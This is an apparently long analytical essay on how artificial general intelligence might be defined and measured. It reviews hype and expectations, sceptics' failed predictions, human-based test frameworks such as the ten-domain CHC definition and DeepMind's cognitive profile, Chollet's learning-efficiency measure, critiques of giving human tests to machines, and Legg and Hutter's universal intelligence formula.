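An optimistic forecast can have large effects even if it turns out to be wrong. The sociology of expectations is the study of these effects, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) gave an overview of it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Borup and Konrad, who both co-wrote that editorial, had already explained in a workshop paper, *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (2004), that a technology often begins with a vague promise. The promise attracts funders, who want to know what the technology will actually do. Their questions turn the promise into specific requirements, and researchers get money and staff to meet them. The results lead to a new promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and product may shrink over time, but it doesn't always.

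In this way a promise creates obligations. The vague promise of AGI, for example, became a term in a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied it to $100 billion in profits. Shared expectations also coordinate people who never meet. If chip makers, universities and governments all expect AGI, they will build factories, train students and write laws for it, which may bring it closer.

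Expectations can also collapse. Mitchell describes how funding for AI fell sharply after two critical government reviews in the early 1970s, and again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these periods AI winters. McDermott warned of the second in 1984, when he imagined funding collapsing after autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

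Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most when a technology has not yet proved useful but still needs investment. This implies that AI companies would be especially optimistic about systems that do not exist yet, and more optimistic than people with nothing to sell. Vicsek et al. (2026) found some evidence for this in *Disappointment or hype*, an analysis of AI coverage in three leading American newspapers. Articles were more positive in tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The coverage as a whole was cautious, so journalists do not simply repeat what companies tell them. The AI Now Institute is more worried, and argues that the promise of imminent AGI biases many debates about how AI is affecting society.

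Bareis (2026) goes further in *Ask Me Anything*, concluding that the people who drive hype do not care whether their claims are true, so they are not exactly lying. He studied the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles from late 2022 to August 2024. It is hard to see how public statements could establish indifference to the truth, since a sincere enthusiast and an indifferent salesman may use the same words. Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so anyone who uses his definition must show that a claim is implausible before calling it hype, and cannot use the label as evidence against it.

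The sociology of expectations cannot show whether a particular company statement is true. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. If an executive in his position had a 90 percent chance of saying this when AGI was close and an 80 percent chance when it was not, someone who began at even odds should raise their estimate that AGI is close only to about 53 percent. Brockman's incentives make his statement weak evidence that AGI is close, but they are not evidence that it is far away. Finding out whether it is close requires looking at what the systems can do and how accurate company leaders have been in the past.

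### Sceptics' failed predictions

Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In 1965 Dreyfus called everyday, context-dependent activity "totally intractable" for digital computers. His examples included translating a natural language, solving riddles and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. Language models now do the first two routinely, and by 2015 a program was classifying photographs more accurately than a trained human annotator. Dreyfus also suspected that chess programs would face a fundamental limit, because good players interpret ideas such as "danger" differently depending on the position. Deep Blue beat the world champion without resolving ambiguity in the way he thought necessary.

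According to a hostile MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players, though it lost to all the advanced ones.

Marcus's record is more mixed. He argued in 2022 that making models larger would not solve their core problems, and he predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, as it did for many users when OpenAI released it in 2025. But GPT-6 Astra's results a year later make it hard to argue that progress had stalled. They do not refute his narrower claim about model size, because new training methods may have contributed to the better scores, and a model with a higher average score can still have the flaws he has in mind.

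Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he was attacking one kind of AI. Dreyfus and his brother later distinguished a school that built programs from logic and explicit rules from one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. The first school largely failed at everyday language, as he had predicted, and the recent successes came from neural networks. In 1965 he had written that progress would have to wait for a different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. This defense only partly succeeds. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, but he had also argued that digital computers could not cope with ambiguity because they work in discrete steps. Neural networks run on digital computers, so he was wrong about the machines' limits.

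Sceptics can also stop predicting that AI will never do a given task, and claim only that an AI that does it will not thereby gain the other abilities a human who can do it would have. Deep Blue is good evidence for this weaker claim, and Marcus relies on a similar one when he disputes that AGI has already arrived. But the weaker claim is harder to refute, because a system always lacks some further ability. A fair test requires sceptics to name that ability in advance, as Dreyfus did with ping-pong.

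## The view that human cognition is the right yardstick

If an AI's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another, testers can measure each ability separately. Psychologists have measured people's abilities this way for more than a century, and some AI researchers now want to use psychologists' theories and tests to measure how close a machine is to AGI. These researchers agree with Mitchell and Marcus that an AI can have one human ability and lack another, so they think tests should cover the whole range of human abilities. Marcus co-wrote one of the main proposals.

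### Reasons to compare AI with people

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that anyone specifying general intelligence must look to humans, because humans are the only existing example of it.

Human tests also cover abilities that AI benchmarks neglect. Burnell and colleagues say that many useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but that there are large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI systems with impressive results on complex benchmarks could solve only about half of their tests, many of which are simple for people.

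Employers have a rough idea of what a competent adult can do, so comparing an AI with people could also help them decide which work to give it. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any major faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can manage. One that cannot plan, for example, would probably struggle with long projects. But they admit researchers still need to demonstrate these links, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their scores do not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

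### The ten-domain definition

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI only if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory relies mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a maze for a path at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree.

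The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, society and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
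| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
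| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's 10 percent is split among narrower abilities. Planning counts for 1 percent of the total, the same as keeping a musical beat, while speech recognition counts for 4 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be just as reasonable. They also specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same system different totals.

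Both models score zero for storing long-term memories. In a typical test, the user discusses a draft novel with the system and asks the next day how it ends. People find this easy, but these models stop learning when their training ends and start each new session with no memory of the last.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scores are now out of date. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the scores do not measure how close that year's models are to the definition.

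In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps in current models' scores. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, a model from May 2024 scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, while people average 88.9 percent. Khoja and Hiscott think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

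### When one ability is missing

A system that scored 100 percent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would, if it worked in an office, forget every colleague and instruction overnight. Its average would still be 90 percent, which sounds very close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this example themselves, warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

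Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that penalize uneven abilities. He raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values give more influence to the weakest scores. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Here is how a system with nine perfect scores would do at three levels of memory:

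| Average | Memory at 0 | Memory at 10 | Memory at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 90 | 91 | 93 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 81 | 87 | 91 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 79 | 89 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 53 | 81 |

Fourati's final measure is the mean of these averages over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 a score of 24 percent, down from GPT-5's 58 percent in the definition's first version.

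Amnesia barely lowers the ordinary average, but it lowers the geometric mean too much. The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 79 when memory improves from nothing to very poor. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because of this substitution, and a smaller substitute would lower both that mean and the final score of 24. As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relationship.

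Fourati's measure also gives odd results for people. A deaf adult might score close to zero in auditory processing, and the geometric mean would put her overall intelligence close to zero too, even though she clearly has general intelligence. Being unable to form new memories would interfere with far more of a person's life and work than being deaf, so a good measure should penalize some gaps more than others. Neither the ordinary average nor Fourati's does this.

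A high pass mark is a simpler partial solution. When all domains have equal weight, a system can score above 95 percent only if it earns more than half the marks in every domain, so a system with complete amnesia could not reach the threshold in Khoja's forecast.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they would still measure it.

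They also set conditions for the comparison with a sample of adults. Testers should give the system and the people many tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and should stay private so that the answers do not end up in training data. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each of the ten scores in the profile should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, since a model may give very different answers when it repeats a task.

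Google DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), ranked systems from "emerging" to "superhuman", with the levels in between set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. It rated performance and generality separately but did not provide a set of tests. The 2026 framework lists the faculties to test, explains how to collect human scores, and replaces the single level with a profile. It also compares systems with a broad sample of adults instead of skilled adults. This can make a large difference on specialized tasks, because a system that knows more contract law than the median adult may know much less than the median lawyer.

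The two proposals also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some uses of tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a system might search a database because its own recall is unreliable, or reread a long record of earlier work because it cannot form lasting memories. They argue that rereading takes too much computation when a task depends on weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will actually use. They acknowledge that this is like rating a person as more intelligent when she has a calculator, and that a memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up the answers. Testing with tools suits a user who only wants correct answers, but a researcher needs to test without them to learn why a system fails.

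So far, the framework is only a plan for measurement. The profiles in the 2026 paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce reliable profiles.

### Thresholds that most people would fail

A standard can sound like ordinary human ability but exclude most people. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities. They say a college degree is not enough, so a historian who has forgotten calculus would fall short despite her degree.

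Most adults would fail even a requirement to beat the median adult in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher. But if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would still be one in eleven. Requiring the 99th percentile in every faculty would exclude almost everyone.

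Whether this is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. It would be inconsistent to call people generally intelligent but deny the label to an AI because it fails a test that most people would also fail. But an employer who wants to replace a whole department with a single AI system has good reason to set a higher standard, because people in a department can cover for one another's weaknesses, while the system would have to do all of their work by itself.

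### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

A system can also do well on a human test because its developers trained it on millions of similar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such a result measures skill, and that developers can buy skill with enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. In simplified form, his measure for a single task is:

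generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has practiced. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on an equally unfamiliar task, and both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, their denominators (knowledge plus experience) are 20 and 100, so the first is five times as intelligent on this task. The full measure averages over many tasks and considers different ways of training for each.

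Chollet uses humans as the reference in two ways. He argues that any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that the range humans can handle is the one people can understand and care about. He also wants people and machines to start from similar knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), therefore uses colored-grid puzzles that require only basic ideas children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series.

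These puzzles only approximate his definition. The formula measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest computer programs that could represent them, and no general method can calculate that length exactly. Applying the formula to people would also require estimating how much useful knowledge evolution has built into the brain, which nobody can do with any confidence.

Chollet's definition still accounts for how much help a system had in learning a skill, which the ten-domain score leaves out. GPT-5 earns full marks in mathematics regardless of how many worked solutions its developers trained it on. Learning efficiency matters most when a job keeps changing, whereas a company that needs the same calculation every day has no reason to care how efficiently its software learned.

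### Whether theories of human differences apply to machines

CHC theory describes how people differ. It is based on factor analysis, which cannot detect an ability that everyone has equally. Intelligence tests also rely on correlations that may not hold for machines. A person who can repeat a long list of numbers backward tends to be good at reasoning too, but a simple program can reverse a million numbers without being able to reason.

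Burnell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI will develop abilities with no human counterpart. They therefore test what a system can do without assuming that it works like a brain. This makes the human abilities a checklist, which can be useful even if CHC theory is wrong about machines. But success on one item then doesn't guarantee success on related items outside the test.

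In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) investigated whether AI test scores have the same structure as human ones. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain this. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real cause of performance or just a summary of the correlations between tests. Krakauer treated 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking 14 tests, although 58 percent of the scores were missing. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

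Eight of the benchmarks had enough data to compare with one another, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Among the 19 models with complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human studies. Part of this is because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent.

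The "fall" in his title comes from comparing models released at about the same time. The common factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 percent among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies taking different approaches after they had all been building larger versions of similar models. However, each group contained only seven models. Saturation might also have contributed, because the remaining differences between models on a saturated test are largely noise. He saw signs of a second factor in later models that separated reasoning from recall, but none of his statistical tests confirmed it.

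Krakauer also reports that after he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing the common factor is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, which forces each model's above-average results to be balanced by below-average ones. With five tests that contribute about equally, as these did, this alone would produce an average correlation of around −0.25, so his finding is poor evidence of a trade-off.

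The strong common factor means that models good at one of these benchmarks were usually good at the rest. Humans show a similar pattern, but the cause may be different, since developers train models on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same tests. The five core benchmarks also cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. A common factor reflects differences between models, so it cannot reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory, that test would not correlate with anything, and the other benchmarks could still produce a strong common factor.

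## The view that human cognition is the wrong yardstick

A checklist of human abilities leaves out whatever people do badly or cannot do at all. Some researchers go further and argue that human cognition is the wrong standard for judging AI. They give three independent reasons. People are specialists, so matching them would not make a machine general. The word "human" does not specify whom to compare a machine with. And a test that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a machine.

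### Humans as specialists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has dismissed general intelligence as "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive what they lack.

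Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. A programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and that people are bad at chess. The example is meant to answer those who say that humanity is general because its members can specialize in anything from medicine to plumbing, since Carlsen has specialized in chess all his life and still plays far worse than the machines.

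Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

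That answer shows that people are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were. No machine could handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems either, so by this standard nothing is general. "General" is more useful as a matter of degree. A general practitioner cannot treat every disease, but she can treat many more kinds than a heart surgeon. The chess example does support the narrower conclusion that the best human performance can be far below what is possible.

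Goldfeder and colleagues also think that specialized systems will beat general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. They also point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress at predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task.

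The theorem is weaker support than it appears, because "every possible problem" includes endless problems with no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common; learning to read, for example, helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure. GPT-6 Astra's success on FrontierMath also shows that a general-purpose model can excel at a specialized subject, although a mathematics system might have done as well for less money. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it developed specialized parts internally. This makes their prediction hard to test, since they could attribute a broad system's success to specialization.

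### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks, because the list of possible skills is endless and nobody could test them all.

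Goldfeder and colleagues have not published a test of learning speed, and anyone designing one would have to decide what level of skill a system must reach. Suppose one system learns to keep accounts as well as a competent bookkeeper in two hours but never gets any better, while another takes twenty hours and ends up better than any bookkeeper. The first is faster if the target is competence, but only the second reaches a superhuman target. Testers would also have to decide how to measure speed, because doubling the number of chips might halve the hours a system needs without changing how much it learns from each example. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, partly avoids this problem by counting experience instead of hours.

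Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define "useful". They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others. This matters because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning as much as to performance. No system could learn quickly across all possible tasks, so SAI is feasible only because its definition excludes the useless ones. OpenAI's charter narrows the range of tasks in a similar way by referring to economically valuable work, and they object that a definition limited to such work is not general. Their own proposal avoids that objection mainly because it doesn't use the word "general".

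### "Human" as an undefined comparator

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) raises a different problem, this one in the mathematics of comparing an AI with humans. People vary in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score, and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. An accountant with a spreadsheet and an afternoon can do far more than the same accountant with a pencil and one minute. Majumdar therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

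He proposes that anyone who calls a system AGI should specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. He also proves that the same system can qualify with one mix of tasks and fail with another. For example, a system that answers every tax question correctly and every plumbing question wrongly scores 95 percent on a test with 95 questions about tax and the other 5 about plumbing, but 5 percent if those numbers are swapped.

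Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. His proof does not support this, because it covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, and a system never fails on the original mix, then replacing 1 percent of the tasks with ones it cannot do leaves it well within the limit. A tiny change would matter only to a system that was already close to the limit.

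These proofs apply equally to a test that compares one AI with another, so none of them is specifically about people. Majumdar's criticism of the comparator is fair when applied to company definitions that mention "humans" without saying which ones, but Burnell and colleagues largely answer it with a representative sample of adults, tested under the same conditions as the AI. A better sample would not remove Majumdar's further objection, which is that people do well on the tasks their environment has prepared them for and fail at others that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Even exactly matching a well-chosen sample would therefore not make a system general in his sense.

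### Human tests given to machines

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) argues that an AI's score on a human intelligence or personality test may not mean what it would mean for a person. The paper compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. The concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure.

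Psychologists establish validity for a particular population. They start with a theory of a trait, write questions that should reflect it, give the questions to a sample of people, and use the answers to estimate how closely each question tracks the trait. In the simplest model, a person's answer to a question is:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The loading is important because it shows how strongly answers to a question depend on the trait. A question about enjoying parties should have a high loading on extraversion, because extraverts and introverts answer it differently. If the loading is zero for language models, the question doesn't measure extraversion in them, even if their average answer matches the human average. Psychologists say a test has "measurement invariance" if members of different groups who have the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each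 answer. Sühr and colleagues found that the loadings they estimated from a language model's answers to a personality test differed from the human ones.

They also show that a model can easily look human by accident. Personality tests often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some of them, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits, so this model would seem to have a normal personality.

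That trick would not work on a reasoning test, where answers are right or wrong, but the score can still be misleading. As Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, developers can study the kind of puzzle an intelligence test uses, solve its general form themselves, and write the solution into a program. The score then reflects the developers' intelligence more than the program's. Thomas Evans did something like this in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY.

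Benchmarks written for machines have similar problems when people treat them as measures of intelligence. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. A simple average therefore gives law almost six times as much weight, although nobody has shown that law is a better sign of intelligence. A new benchmark doesn't necessarily measure intelligence just because models that score high on it also do well on older ones. Sühr and colleagues note that all the scores might reflect how much computing power went into training, which could also explain much of the common factor Krakauer found.

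These objections are strong when a trait is inferred from a score, but much weaker when the test is a sample of the work itself. A company that wants invoices sorted can test a system on its own invoices, and doesn't need to know whether the system sorts them by the same mental process as a clerk. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

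In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter apply a similar argument to a well-known benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One requires translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another requires knowing how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. The organizers tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model got it right.

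| Model | Score (percent) | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | Launch, early 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | Launch, early 2025 |
| o1 | 8 | Launch, early 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 24.5 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | January 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3 | January 2026 |

The launch scores were bound to be low because the organizers had removed the questions that models of the time could answer, so the scores don't show how far those models were from human experts in general. An expert on hummingbird anatomy would probably also fail the question about the tombstone, because it is outside their field.

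Riemer and Peter argue that the later improvement does not mean models are approaching human intelligence. They write that people can reasonably expect a law student who passes the bar exam to be a competent lawyer, because the understanding she needed to pass carries over to the job. A model that passes has only shown that it can produce answers that look correct. They also say that developers optimize their models for this kind of exam, and that a system which learned its abilities from patterns in text has no intelligence underneath the language.

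The point about the law student is sound, and some lawyers have already trusted AI too much. Sühr and colleagues mention three whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. But Riemer and Peter go too far when they say that a model's score measures only its performance on the test. A model that answers thousands of new legal questions correctly will probably answer the next one correctly too, even if it cannot reassure a nervous client. We have to test the model to find out how far its success extends, because a general claim about what lies beneath language cannot settle that. The exam's creators were more careful, writing that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself suggest AGI.

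### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to people. An IQ score compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter thought such a comparison would not work for machines, because some might be many orders of magnitude more capable than others and the population of machines would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute scale that could measure a fly, a person and a chess computer.

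They began with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act on that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **μ** is one environment, and **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
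- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but most people would consider 10 the intelligent answer. Giving more weight to simple environments rewards agents that reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use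 of Occam's razor.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and a weight of 1/8, and the other with a 5-bit description and a weight of 1/32. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Agent B earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. A's score is 0.125, and B's is (0.5 × 1/8) + (1 × 1/32), or about 0.094. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, even though B does reasonably well in both environments.

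But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", an idealized computer that someone has to choose. A different one might have a short instruction for something that takes the first machine many steps, and could swap the two lengths:

| Reference machine | Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
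| Alternative | 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.141 |

B now leads by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed. This effect is limited because any reference machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. If the translation takes 2 bits, no environment's weight can change by more than a factor of 4, as in the example. If it takes 20 bits, a weight could change by a factor of about a million.

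Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that for any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They chose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, which gives rewards only until the agent deviates from that strategy. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one.

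Simple environments also dominate the score. An environment with a 100-bit description has a weight of less than one in a million trillion trillion. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments are more complex than this, yet performance in them has almost no effect on the score. IBM's Deep Blue would get a very low score, since chess is only one fairly complex environment. This matches most people's view that it had no general intelligence. But Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would really score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

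Nobody can check this, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the score by running agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and noted that building a practical test was not straightforward. The formula is most useful as a definition that does not mention people. Nobody can currently use it to determine which of two commercial models is more intelligent. Legg has since co-written the Google DeepMind framework that compares AI with a sample of adults.

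### Other reference points

Testers can also compare an AI with **earlier AI systems**. Elo ratings in chess do this without involving people. By these ratings, the best program of 2020 would be expected to take about 98 percent of the points in a match against the best program of 2006. Such comparisons still work long after machines have passed every human, and they show how fast a field is moving. They do not show whether either system is good enough for a given job, and the rankings may not carry over to other tasks. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that rankings of models are stable across related tests only when the models learned from the same data.

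Another option is **an absolute task**, such as proving an open theorem. The result does not depend on a sample of test-takers, and mathematicians can check the proof. Success is also strong evidence that the system did more than copy an answer from its training data. But one proof does not show how many other theorems the system tried and failed to prove, or whether it can do anything besides mathematics. The theorem may also have been open because few people had tried. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a more ordinary absolute task, the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

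**Cost per finished task** is the most useful measure for a buyer. Suppose each attempt costs $2, checking it costs $5, and half of all attempts succeed. A finished task costs $14 on average. If the success rate rises to 70 percent, the cost falls to $10. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure, but an undetected mistake in a medical record could cost far more than the system saves. The cost can also fall because electricity or chips get cheaper, so a lower cost does not prove that the system has become more capable.

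**Thresholds of harm** are more relevant to a regulator, who may want to test whether a system can break into a hospital's network without help. A narrow system could cross this threshold and a broad one might not, so AGI is the wrong thing to watch for here. But a system below the threshold may still cause other kinds of harm, and a regulator would learn little from this test about what the system is good for.

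### Whether people can be left out

Defenders of the human yardstick can reply that most of these alternatives still depend on people. Nobody can tell whether an SAI is "superhuman" without knowing how well humans do, and a task has utility only if it is useful to someone. A theorem is open because no human has proved it. A buyer who learns that a task costs $10 will want to know what an employee would charge. Even a threshold of harm often involves a human comparison, such as how much more damage a novice could do with the system than with a search engine. Universal intelligence depends on people least, but people still have to choose the reference machine, and any practical version would test only the environments they selected.

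This reply does not distinguish between people choosing the tasks and people being the standard for scoring them. Engineers test how much weight a bridge can carry because people need to cross it, but they do not express the result as a multiple of what a person can carry. Similarly, people can choose tasks that matter to them and score an AI by how many it completes, what they cost, or how it compares with last year's model. Human interests will always influence which tasks are worth testing, but a comparison with human performance is needed only for questions about people, such as whether an AI could replace an employee or whether its advice is better than a doctor's.

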